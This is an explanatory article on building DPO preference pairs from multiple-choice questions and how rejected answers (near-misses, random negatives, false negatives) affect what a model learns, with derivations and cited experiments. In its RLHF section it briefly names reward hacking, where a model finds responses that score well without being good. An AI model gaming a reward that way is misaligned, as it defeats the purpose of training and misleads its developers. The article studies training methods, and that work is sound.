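# How the choice of rejected answers shapes what preference training on multiple-choice data teaches

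## From a multiple-choice question to a preference pair

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse, to make a language model more likely to give the better response relative to the worse one. Developers use it mostly on chat assistants, where people or other models judge which response is better. For a multiple-choice question, the answer key already provides that judgment. The correct option is the better response, and any wrong option can serve as the worse one.

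The two responses are usually called the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The answer key determines the chosen answer but not the rejected one, because a question has many more wrong answers than the few listed among its options. A designer can use one of the listed wrong answers, take one from elsewhere, or have a model generate one. Depending on which they use, the same question can teach a model quite different things.

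### Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which contains people's errors as well as their knowledge. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers. Later training has to select which parts of the model's knowledge appear in its answers.

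Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the next-word training on good examples, such as questions followed by their correct answers. It does not use wrong answers. *Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026) illustrates this with an item from HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short description. A man is sitting on a roof, and in the correct ending he pulls up roofing. SFT trains on that ending and discards the other three, including the one where he holds a Rubik's cube.

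Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses bad responses as well as good ones. After a round of SFT, the model writes pairs of responses and people say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those preferences to score any response. The language model then writes new responses and is trained towards those that score well, while a penalty keeps it close to where it started. This requires several models and constant text generation during training. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe two further problems: reward hacking, where the model finds responses that score well without being good, and mode collapse, where its responses lose variety.

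Direct preference optimization (DPO) also trains on preferences, but it uses no reward model and generates no answers during training. Its data is a fixed file of prompts, chosen answers and rejected answers. For each pair, training computes the probability the model gives each answer, compares it with the probability given by a frozen copy called the reference model, and widens the gap in favour of the chosen answer. (The next section gives the formula.) Like SFT, DPO is supervised learning in the sense that the examples exist before training starts.

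Reinforcement learning on multiple-choice data needs no reward model, because a program can check answers against the key. This removes part of the usual case for DPO. *Omni-Thinker* (2025), which trains one model on several tasks by reinforcement learning, gives an answer a reward of 1 if it matches the reference string and 0 otherwise. But the model still has to write answers throughout training (sixteen per prompt in that project), and exact matching gives no reward to a correct answer that is worded differently. DPO only has to compute the probabilities of two existing strings. Fixed pairs also let the designer choose the wrong answers, which in reinforcement learning are whatever the model happens to produce.

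### Converting a question

A question used in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) illustrates the procedure well. It comes from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a collection of grade-school science questions, and reads "Which substance is a compound?" The options are sodium, chlorine, table salt and salt water. Table salt is correct, because sodium and chlorine are elements and salt water is a mixture.

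To convert the item, a designer uses the question as the prompt, "table salt" as the chosen answer, and one wrong option as the rejected answer. A question with four options yields up to three such pairs, which share a prompt and chosen answer, and the designer may keep them all or draw one. Nobody has to collect preferences. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) notes that the answer key in multiple-choice data supplies positive and negative examples without human annotation.

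The conversion is older than DPO. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) paired the correct ending of each HellaSwag item with one randomly chosen wrong ending. They noted that training on all the options might work better, but did not try it. They trained a model that scores text, as in the reward-model step of RLHF. On HellaSwag it did far better than a model that only imitated correct endings. On tasks with a plain right or wrong outcome, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, training on pairs brought little benefit.

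Askell and colleagues attribute this to ranking, since HellaSwag endings vary in how sensible they are, while code either works or does not. A science question with one correct answer looks more like code, so by this reasoning wrong answers should add little to factual training. Hamdan and Yuret's results on ARC suggest otherwise, so the analogy with code is not enough to settle the question.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives a second reason for caution. It concludes that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen answers and comparatively little on the rejected ones. In multiple-choice data, the answer key fixes the chosen answer, so the designer can vary only the rejected answer, which may well have the smaller effect.

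### Letters or answer text

The ARC question can become a preference pair in two forms. In the letter form, the prompt lists all four options with labels, and the chosen and rejected answers are single letters, "C" and "D". In the text form, the prompt contains only the question, and the answers are "table salt" and "salt water".

Both forms come from testing, where they are common. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) calls the letter form the multiple-choice formulation and the text form the cloze formulation. It also describes a hybrid, in which the prompt lists the options without labels and the model answers in words. The distinction applies directly to training because DPO adjusts the same probabilities that these tests compare.

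In the letter form, a model has to find the right answer and then map it to its label, a step that *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) calls symbol binding. Small models are often bad at this step. Sood and Savelka tested Qwen3 models on HellaSwag before any fine-tuning. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 25.6% by letter, which is about chance, and 36.3% when they compared the probabilities of the endings themselves. The model with 8 billion parameters did better by letter (80.1%) than by text (55.2%). Preference training on letters may therefore teach a small model the answer format before it teaches anything about the subject of the questions.

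The form also determines how much the wording of the rejected answer can matter. Suppose a designer replaces "salt water" with "is playing the piano". In the letter form, the new words go into the prompt, which both answers share, and training still raises the probability of "C" relative to "D". The change makes the question easier, which has some effect on what the model learns, but training does not directly lower the probability of "is playing the piano" as an answer. When the data have only two labels, the designer has no choice of rejected answer. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) builds DPO pairs for judging whether two questions are paraphrases, with the correct label as the chosen answer and the other label as the rejected one.

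In the text form, training lowers the relative probability of the rejected words themselves, along with whatever the model associates with them, including their meaning, length, grammar and topic. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) describes the corresponding weakness in testing, where a text's probability as an answer gets mixed up with its probability as a piece of language. An option can therefore score badly because it is rare or ungrammatical. A rejected answer can be improbable for the same irrelevant reasons.

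When the options are hidden, their order cannot matter, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) observes of cloze scoring. But some questions stop making sense without their options. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, gives the example of an option that reads "none of the above". The ARC question is a less obvious case. Only one of its four options is correct, but if they are hidden, water, sugar and any other compound are also correct answers.

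There is some evidence that training with the text form generalizes better, though it comes from reinforcement learning, not DPO. *Omni-Thinker* compares two models trained on the same questions, one that ends its reasoning with a letter and one that ends with the full text of the answer. On free-form versions of questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style benchmark, the full-text model scored 51% and the letter model 41%. The letter model did slightly better on multiple-choice prompts. The rest of the discussion is about the text form unless otherwise noted.

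### Kinds of rejected answer

Hamdan and Yuret paired the compound question with wrong answers from its own options, another ARC question, and HellaSwag. The table adds "sodium", another option from the compound question, and "sodium chloride", which is not in their paper but is an example of a mistake a careless designer could make.

| Rejected answer | Where it comes from | How it differs from "table salt" |
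|---|---|---|
| salt water | the same question | Near-miss: a mixture, though it contains the compound and shares a word with the correct answer |
| sodium | the same question | Easier distractor: an element, which school science contrasts with compounds |
| reduce the energy requirements | another ARC question | Random negative: scientific in tone, but not the name of a substance |
| is playing the piano | HellaSwag | Random negative: wrong topic and wrong grammar |
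| sodium chloride | an addition for illustration | False negative: the chemical name of table salt, and so a true answer |

In this table and later, a distractor is a wrong option that somebody wrote for the question. A near-miss is a false answer that is plausible and close to the correct one. How plausible it is depends partly on the model. For a model that has not learned to distinguish elements from compounds, "sodium" may be as plausible as "salt water".

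Rejected answers also differ in who produced them. An on-policy negative is a sample from the model in training, and an off-policy negative comes from people or from another model. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese family of language models, describes a recent on-policy procedure for general chat data. The developers drew four responses to each prompt from their own fine-tuned model, had another model score them, and made the best response the chosen answer and the worst the rejected one. They then threw out pairs in which one response was more than one and a half times as long as the other, so that length would not give the difference away. (Strictly, such samples are on-policy only when DPO begins, because the model changes and the file does not.)

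*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which builds language tutors for low-resource languages, uses off-policy answers for both sides of each pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the chosen answers, and small Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models wrote the rejected ones. The chosen answers in such pairs are better, but they also come from a different model than the rejected ones, and the model being trained can learn to recognise which model wrote an answer.

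Whether a negative is on-policy depends on its source, so the same words can be either. "Salt water" is off-policy when it comes from the exam and on-policy when the model gives it as an answer. In the on-policy case, we also know that this model makes this mistake.

### When2Call, a conversion in practice

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) carried out the conversion on a larger scale, using questions about tool use. In each item, a model receives a user's request and descriptions of programs it may call, such as a weather service. It then has four options: answer directly, call a tool, ask the user for missing information, or say that the available tools can't fulfill the request. A language model, Mixtral 8x22B, wrote the new questions and the wrong options, and the correct tool calls came from existing datasets.

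For each item, the correct option became the chosen answer and one wrong option became the rejected answer. Ross and colleagues sampled the type of wrong option uniformly, so an item whose correct answer is a follow-up question was equally likely to be paired with a direct answer, a tool call or an admission of inability. To protect the model's skill at calling tools, they added an equal number of pairs in which the chosen answer is a correct tool call and the rejected answer is a near-miss, made by removing a required parameter, changing a value or leaving out one of several calls.

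The preference training used reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), a relative of DPO. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 31.9 on the benchmark's F1 measure after ordinary tool-use training, 49.4 when the fine-tuning data also included correct When2Call answers, and 52.4 with preference training. On a separate test of making correct tool calls, adding the When2Call answers to the fine-tuning data lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 57.5%, because the model then called tools too rarely. With preference training, accuracy was 62.5%. The smaller model lost some accuracy on that test with both methods, but less with preference training.

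These results show that the conversion works, but they are weak evidence about whether uniform sampling is a good way to choose rejected answers, because they compare fine-tuning with preference training, and the two runs differed in data as well as loss. Uniform sampling also leaves some regularities in the pairs. Every question in When2Call requires a tool, so a direct answer is never correct, yet it should be the rejected answer in about a third of the sampled pairs. A model could do well on those pairs by avoiding direct answers, without looking at the tools. This habit would not hurt its performance on the benchmark, but it would be a problem when a question needs no tool.

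### What a pair can teach

If a model trained on many pairs like the one about table salt prefers the chosen answer nearly every time, there are at least three different things it could have learned that would produce that result.

The model may have become better at telling true answers from false ones (factual discrimination). If so, it prefers "table salt" because table salt is a compound and salt water is not, and it should also do better on new questions with plausible wrong options.

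The model may instead have learned a surface cue, a feature that separates chosen from rejected answers without regard to truth. If the rejected answers are phrases like "is playing the piano", the model can get every pair right by preferring names of substances. Such a model would improve on tests where the cue is present but fail to choose between "table salt" and "salt water", because both are names of substances.

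Or the training may have suppressed valid answers. With "sodium chloride" as the rejected answer, the loss pushes down the probability of a true answer, and the probabilities of related true answers may fall with it. Even "table salt" can become less probable while its lead over the rejected answer grows, an effect that researchers call likelihood displacement. A multiple-choice test can easily miss this damage because it only checks whether the correct option scores higher than the listed wrong ones. Finding it requires measuring the probabilities of the true answers, or asking the question without options and reading what the model writes.

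## How the rejected answer enters the loss

For each pair, the DPO loss uses only the four probabilities that the model in training and the reference model give to the two answers. Whether an answer is true is not an input, so much of what different wrong answers can teach follows from the formula alone.

### The loss and its gradient

Write $x$ for the question, $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the letters stand for "winner" and "loser"). The model in training gives an answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, and the reference model gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The loss that Rafailov and colleagues proposed is

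$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \sigma(m)], \qquad m = \beta\,\big(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The logarithm $\Delta(y)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability relative to the reference model. The margin $m$ is the difference between the two answers' values of $\Delta$, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 by default. The logistic function $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the file.

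The formula comes from the RLHF objective, where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty that keeps the model close to the reference model. For any reward function $r$, the best model under that objective is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. Solving for $r$ shows that any model implies a reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant that depends only on the question. Rafailov and colleagues put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons in which the probability of preferring one answer is $\sigma$ of the difference in reward. The constant cancels in the difference, so $\sigma(m)$ is the implied probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$.

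The Bradley–Terry model describes judges who sometimes disagree, but with an answer key, "table salt" wins every comparison. The implied probability of that win can approach 1 but never reach it, so the loss on a pair keeps falling as long as the margin grows.

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\big].$$

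Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient, so one term pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the other pushes the rejected answer's probability down. Both terms are weighted by $\sigma(-m)$, which equals $1 - \sigma(m)$, the difference between the answer key's probability of 1 that the chosen answer is better and the probability the model implies. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) notes that the gradient stays the same if this weight is treated as a constant. A DPO step is then an SFT step on the chosen answer plus a reversed SFT step on the rejected answer, both scaled by the same factor.

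### The weight on easy and hard pairs

Training normally starts with the model equal to the reference model. Both logarithms are then zero, so the margin is zero and every pair has a weight of one half, whatever its rejected answer.

Suppose the model initially gives "table salt" a probability of 0.40, "salt water" 0.35, and "is playing the piano" one in a million. Table salt is then 400,000 times as likely as the piano answer, but only slightly more likely than salt water. DPO still gives both pairs the same weight at the start, because the margin measures change since training began rather than how well the model already separates the answers.

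It does discount them later, as the margin grows. The table gives the weight at several margins and how much the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one must grow to reach each margin at $\beta = 0.1$.

| Margin $m$ | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ | Growth in the odds since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 7-fold |
| 1 | 0.27 | 22,000-fold |
| 2 | 0.12 | 490-million-fold |
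| 4 | 0.02 | about $2 \times 10^{17}$-fold |

A pair with a margin of 4 contributes almost nothing. But at $\beta = 0.1$ the odds have to change enormously to reach that margin, so easy pairs can keep influencing training long after the model has nothing useful to learn from them. A larger $\beta$ shortens this period. With $\beta = 0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, a margin of 2 requires only a 55-fold change in the odds.

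The weight also affects stability. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without such a weight. They found that the unweighted method can cause a language model to degenerate.

For multiple-choice data, the shrinking weight probably helps most when a dataset mixes near-misses with random negatives. A model that learns to avoid one off-topic phrase can avoid thousands, so margins on the random negatives are likely to grow quickly, and the near-misses then account for more of the gradient. If the dataset contains only random negatives, the whole gradient shrinks as those margins grow.

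### One question, three rejected answers

In a simplified setting, each answer is one symbol with its own logit, a raw score that the model converts into a probability by exponentiating it and dividing by the sum of the exponentiated logits of all answers. Training on a single pair with DPO then raises the chosen logit by an amount proportional to $\beta\sigma(-m)$, lowers the rejected logit by the same amount, and leaves the other logits unchanged. The step size does not depend on how probable the rejected answer is.

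Suppose the starting probabilities are 0.40 for "table salt" (the chosen answer), 0.35 for "salt water", 0.10 for "sodium chloride" and 0.15 for everything else, and training raises the chosen logit by 1 and lowers the rejected logit by 1. If the rejected answer is "salt water", the values before rescaling are $0.40 \times e = 1.087$ for "table salt" and $0.35 / e = 0.129$ for "salt water", while the other answers stay at a combined 0.25. The total is 1.466, so the final probability of "table salt" is $1.087/1.466 = 0.74$. The other columns are calculated the same way.

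| Answer | Start | After rejecting "salt water" | After rejecting "is playing the piano" | After rejecting "sodium chloride" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| table salt | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| salt water | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| sodium chloride | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| everything else | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With the random negative, the probability of table salt rises from 0.40 to 0.64, almost entirely because of the chosen term. The piano answer's probability was already only one millionth, so lowering it frees almost nothing for the other answers. Raising the chosen logit by 1 without rejecting anything would also give 0.64. Salt water falls to 0.21 only because table salt takes a larger share of the total. The odds of table salt against salt water rise from 1.1 to 3.1, compared with 8.4 when salt water is the rejected answer.

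SFT would do about as well as training on the piano pair. An SFT step raises the correct answer's logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability, so it already lowers the most probable wrong answers the most. A step of size 1 on "table salt" would raise its logit by 0.60 and lower that of "salt water" by 0.35, bringing the odds of "table salt" over "salt water" to about 3.0.

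Rejecting "sodium chloride" cuts the probability of a true answer from 0.10 to 0.02. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the piano pair also reduces the probability, to 0.06. A multiple-choice test that offers "table salt" and "salt water" would not reveal the difference, since the odds between those two are 3.1 in both cases. The training curve would not reveal it either, because the chosen and rejected logits have moved 2 apart in all three columns, so the margin is 0.2 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.60 each time.

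Answers usually consist of several tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. As *GAW-PO* (2026) points out, standard DPO counts all the tokens of a rejected answer equally, whether or not they make it wrong. GAW-PO instead gives each rejected token a weight between 0 and 1. The distractor "sodium" shows why this can matter. Rejecting it lowers the probability of beginning an answer with "sodium", which makes "sodium chloride" less likely. It also lowers the probability of stopping after "sodium", which makes "chloride" more likely to follow. Which effect is larger depends on the model.

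When answers have several tokens, easy negatives can also produce larger updates than hard ones, even when the weights are equal. After the first token, the chosen and rejected answers have different preceding text, so the cancellation that left all other logits unchanged no longer holds. The downward push on a rejected token's logit is then proportional to one minus its probability, so an improbable token gets nearly the full push and a highly probable one gets very little. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes instability in DPO to oversized, uninformative updates from easy negatives. To reduce these updates, it multiplies the rejected answer's term by a factor that shrinks as the model's probability for that answer falls.

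In the one-symbol model, the chosen answer always gains, but the loss does not require this. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rethinking DPO* that training can keep reducing the loss by driving the rejected answer's probability towards zero, regardless of what happens to the chosen one. Their example uses reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the same as those for table salt and sodium chloride here. If training reduced table salt to 0.04 and sodium chloride to 0.0001, the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ would be 0.49. If it raised table salt to 0.80 and halved sodium chloride to 0.05, the loss would be higher, at 0.63. In the lower-loss case, most of the probability has gone to answers outside the pair. This can happen in a real network because related answers share parameters, so lowering the probability of one can also lower that of the other.

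Cho and colleagues also stress that the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected probability grows without bound as that probability approaches zero. In the one-symbol model, the gradient with respect to the logits still stays bounded, because a logit's effect on its probability shrinks at the same rate as the derivative grows. They propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the model's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture of that probability and the reference model's. Lowering the rejected answer's probability can then reduce the loss only by a limited amount, and any further reduction has to come from raising the chosen answer's probability.

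### What the rejected answers determine in the long run

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* derives the optimum of the loss for unlimited pairs and a model that can represent any distribution over answers. For a fixed question, let $\pi_w(y)$ be the share of pairs in which $y$ is the chosen answer and $\pi_l(y)$ the share in which it is the rejected one, and assume that the two answers in a pair are drawn independently. The paper's proof differentiates the loss with respect to the whole distribution, but there is a shorter derivation.

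Take any two answers, $a$ and $b$. The data contain $a$ chosen over $b$ with frequency $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and $b$ chosen over $a$ with frequency $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. If $d$ is the margin of $a$ over $b$, these pairs add to the loss

$$-\,\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)\log\sigma(d) \;-\; \pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)\log\sigma(-d).$$

This is the ordinary loss for predicting a biased coin. It is lowest when $\sigma(d)$ equals the fraction of these pairs in which $a$ wins, which gives

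$$d = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}.$$

The condition holds for all pairs at once if the implied reward of each answer is $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant. Since the implied reward is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the optimum is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

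where $\propto$ means equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. The result does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption.

So DPO weights the reference model's probability for each answer by how often the answer is chosen relative to how often it is rejected, with that ratio raised to the power $1/\beta$. This exponent makes DPO very sensitive to differences in frequency. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so an answer twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected gains a factor of about 1,000, and one only 10% more common gains a factor of 2.6.

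The theorem is more informative for multiple-choice data when applied to a property of answers, pooled over many questions. Suppose the model could learn only whether an answer has the right topic and grammatical form, and that 95% of correct answers do. (These percentages are invented.) If 95% of the distractors do too, the ratio is 1 and the model learns nothing about this property. If the rejected answers are HellaSwag endings and only 5% of them fit, the ratio is 19 for answers that fit and 1/19 for those that don't. The model will then strongly favour answers that fit the question, but the odds between table salt and salt water, both of which fit, will not change.

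If the labels are right, truth separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones in both files. In the HellaSwag pairs, an easier property also separates them, and the theorem does not determine which of the two a real model will learn. Near-miss rejected answers help by making the easier properties equally common among chosen and rejected answers, so that training does not reward those properties. Any property that remains more common in one group still affects the reward, as length would if correct options tended to be longer than distractors.

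If one model wrote the chosen answers and a weaker model wrote the rejected ones, as in the language-tutor data described earlier, the ratio also compares the models' writing habits, along with their knowledge. If the rejected answers are samples from the reference model, then at $\beta = 1$ the reference terms cancel and the optimum is the distribution of chosen answers, so DPO has the same target as SFT. At $\beta = 0.1$ the optimum is proportional to $\pi_w^{10}/\pi_{\text{ref}}^{9}$, which goes well beyond imitating the chosen answers and favours those that the reference model rarely gives. The paper has a separate theorem for rejected answers that the model keeps resampling during training.

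The loss treats a false negative, a correct answer labeled as rejected, like any other rejected answer. If "sodium chloride" appears only among the rejected answers to a question, its ratio is zero, as it would be for a wrong answer like "salt water".

### Limits of the theorem for multiple-choice data

The theorem works best when the same answers are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, with different frequencies, as when people disagree about two chat responses. With an answer key, the correct answer is always chosen and never rejected. For the compound question, this makes the ratio for "table salt" infinite, so the optimum gives it all the probability whatever the value of $\beta$. Training stops short of this optimum, at a point that depends on the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the shrinking weights. The value of $\beta$ still affects the path training takes,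 but it no longer sets a finite balance between the answer key and the reference model.

For answers that appear as neither chosen nor rejected, the ratio is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. If the only rejected answer is "is playing the piano", this applies to "salt water", the answer that the model is most likely to get wrong. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves that a DPO step leaves the probability of an absent answer unchanged, but the proof assumes that each answer's log-ratio can change independently. Even in the one-symbol model, the probability of "sodium chloride" fell from 0.10 to 0.07 without the answer appearing in the pair, because the probabilities have to sum to one. In a real network, the parameters that training changes also affect absent answers directly. What happens to those answers depends on how the model generalizes, so a designer who wants to know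 has to measure it.

The independence assumption also fails, since an answer is never both chosen and rejected in the same pair. The letter form shows that the error can be large. Suppose "C" is correct in 30% of items, the other three letters are equally common among the rest, and the designer rejects one of the three wrong letters at random. According to the theorem, a model that could learn only a preference among letters should multiply the odds of "C" against another letter by 31 at $\beta = 0.1$. Calculating the factor directly from the pair frequencies gives 12, which is still large for a modest imbalance in the key.

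*What Matters in Data for DPO?* uses the theorem, along with experiments covered in the next section, to argue that rejected answers play a minor role. The argument is that two sets of rejected answers can differ greatly on answers that are rarely chosen and still give similar ratios. This does not apply well to near-misses. "Salt water" is never a chosen answer, but the reference model gives it a probability of 0.35, and the optimum multiplies the ratio by that probability. It therefore matters a good deal whether "salt water" appears among the rejected answers and is pushed down, or is missing from the data.

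### Several rejected answers at once

A question with four options has three wrong answers, and a designer can put all of them into one loss. Rafailov and colleagues give a version of DPO for complete rankings, based on the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items. An answer key does not rank the wrong answers, so it needs a form in which only first place counts. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, derive one by adding up the probabilities of all rankings that put the chosen answer first. With $r(y)$ for the implied reward $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $K$ rejected answers, it is

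$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{softmax}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{r(y_w)}}{e^{r(y_w)} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{r(y_i)}}\right].$$

With one rejected answer, this is the ordinary DPO loss. With more, the gradient is scaled by one minus the fraction in the formula, and its downward push is divided among the rejected answers in proportion to $e^{r(y_i)}$. A rejected answer with a higher implied reward therefore gets a larger share of the push, which Chen and colleagues regard as built-in selection of hard negatives.

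But here too, the implied reward is relative to the reference model. It starts at zero for every answer, so with three rejected answers the overall weight is 3/4, and "is playing the piano" and "salt water" each get 1/4. The shares diverge only as training lowers some rejected answers more than others. If the log-probability of "salt water" has fallen by 5 and that of the piano answer by 20, then at $\beta = 0.1$ "salt water" gets 82% of the weight the two share. The softmax form therefore puts the most weight on the wrong answers that training has lowered least, which may not be the most probable ones under the model.

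Another option is to average the log-ratios of the rejected answers and put the average into the ordinary loss, so that each rejected answer has equal weight throughout training. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicPO*, studied this form in recommendation, where a language model predicts which song, book or game a user will pick next and the negatives are items the user did not pick. Adding negatives helped up to a point, after which accuracy dropped sharply while the loss kept falling. Most of the negatives were already far less probable than the correct item, and they dominated the average. The negatives that needed correcting were those about as probable as the correct item or more probable, and their share grew from 6.3% to 7.6% during training.

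Hu and colleagues respond by training only on negatives to which the model currently assigns a higher probability than the correct item or, if there are none, on the most probable group of negatives. Unlike the softmax shares, this selection uses the model's actual probabilities. The three distractors of an exam question are less likely to cause the same problem, because someone wrote them to be plausible. The problem could still arise if a designer pads the list with random negatives. With one near-miss and nine random negatives, the averaged loss gives the near-miss a tenth of the downward push.

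A result from vision-language models also suggests that adding negatives does little unless they are well chosen. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the answer text fixed and trains the model to assign it a higher probability with the right image than with three wrong ones. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, ordinary DPO on text pairs improved the average benchmark result by 21.1%. The improvement was 22.2% with randomly sampled wrong images added, and 30.1% with images selected to differ from the right one in varied ways. Li and colleagues argue that a single negative can teach too narrow a lesson. For example, a model trained to reject a picture of a green apple may learn only to avoid green. Their selection favours variety and large differences, so the result supports choosing negatives carefully but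 not choosing near-misses in particular.

All of these losses still push down a true answer if it is among the rejected answers. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) allows several accepted and several rejected answers, and compares the weighted probability of the accepted set with that of the accepted and rejected sets combined. Its gradient favours raising the probability of every accepted answer and lowering that of every rejected one. For the compound question, a designer could accept both "table salt" and "sodium chloride", but the answer key lists only the first, so somebody would have to notice that the second is also true.

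## Near-miss against random wrong answers

The calculation with one-symbol answers suggests that rejecting "is playing the piano" teaches a model little more than supervised fine-tuning would, while rejecting "salt water" teaches it to separate two answers it had nearly confused. Hamdan and Yuret tested something very close to this on real exam questions and found a large difference, but their method is not DPO. In experiments with DPO, the effects are much smaller, and in one set they are reversed.

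### Two adapters and one score

Hamdan and Yuret wanted to vary the number of correct and incorrect examples separately, which DPO does not allow because every pair contains one of each. They therefore trained two versions of the same model, each by adding a small set of weights (a LoRA adapter) and training only those. One adapter learned from questions followed by correct answers, and the other from questions followed by wrong answers. Both used ordinary next-word training, so the second learned to produce wrong answers.

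To answer a test question $x$, they computed the log-likelihood of each option $y$ under both adapters and picked the option with the largest difference:

$$s(y) = \log p_{+}(y \mid x) - \log p_{-}(y \mid x).$$

The combination is called Likra, for likelihood ratio. In an invented example, the correct-answer adapter gives "table salt" a probability of 0.35 and "salt water" 0.40, so on its own that adapter would choose salt water. If the wrong-answer adapter gives the two options 0.20 and 0.45, their scores are 0.56 and −0.12, and the combination chooses table salt.

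Training used a single pass over 6,615 ARC questions, and testing used 1,172 separate questions from ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the collection. For the wrong-answer adapter, each question was paired with one of its own wrong options, chosen at random. Each test question followed 25 solved examples, and each option's log-likelihood was divided by its number of characters to avoid penalizing long options. The table gives accuracy in percent for ARC-Challenge and for HellaSwag, on which Hamdan and Yuret repeated the experiment.

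| Model | Test | No fine-tuning | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

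Adding the wrong answers raised accuracy by at least 11 points in every row, and most of the gain came suddenly. On ARC with Mistral-7B, accuracy rose by nearly 15 points when the number of wrong answers went from 64 to 128, which takes only eight more training steps. Doubling the number of correct answers raised accuracy by less than one point on average.

Hamdan and Yuret argue that wrong answers to a few hundred questions can't contain the science needed for the test, so the base model must already have known it. That seems right about the science, but a hundred examples may also be enough for the model to learn how exam writers tend to word their wrong options. A later section covers this less welcome explanation.

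The correct answers were almost unnecessary. Replacing the correct-answer adapter with the untouched base model left the learning curve much the same, so a few hundred wrong answers alone did better than all 6,615 correct answers. Accuracy peaked when the score gave the correct-answer and wrong-answer adapters about equal weight.

### Where the wrong answers come from

Hamdan and Yuret next trained the wrong-answer adapter separately on same-question, other-question and unrelated wrong answers. More plausible wrong answers gave higher accuracy. But even unrelated text, such as HellaSwag endings after science questions, raised accuracy to about 70%, from 66.3% with correct answers alone. That gain was about a quarter of the gain from same-question wrong answers. Non-science answers from MMLU, an exam-style multiple-choice test, gave similar results to HellaSwag.

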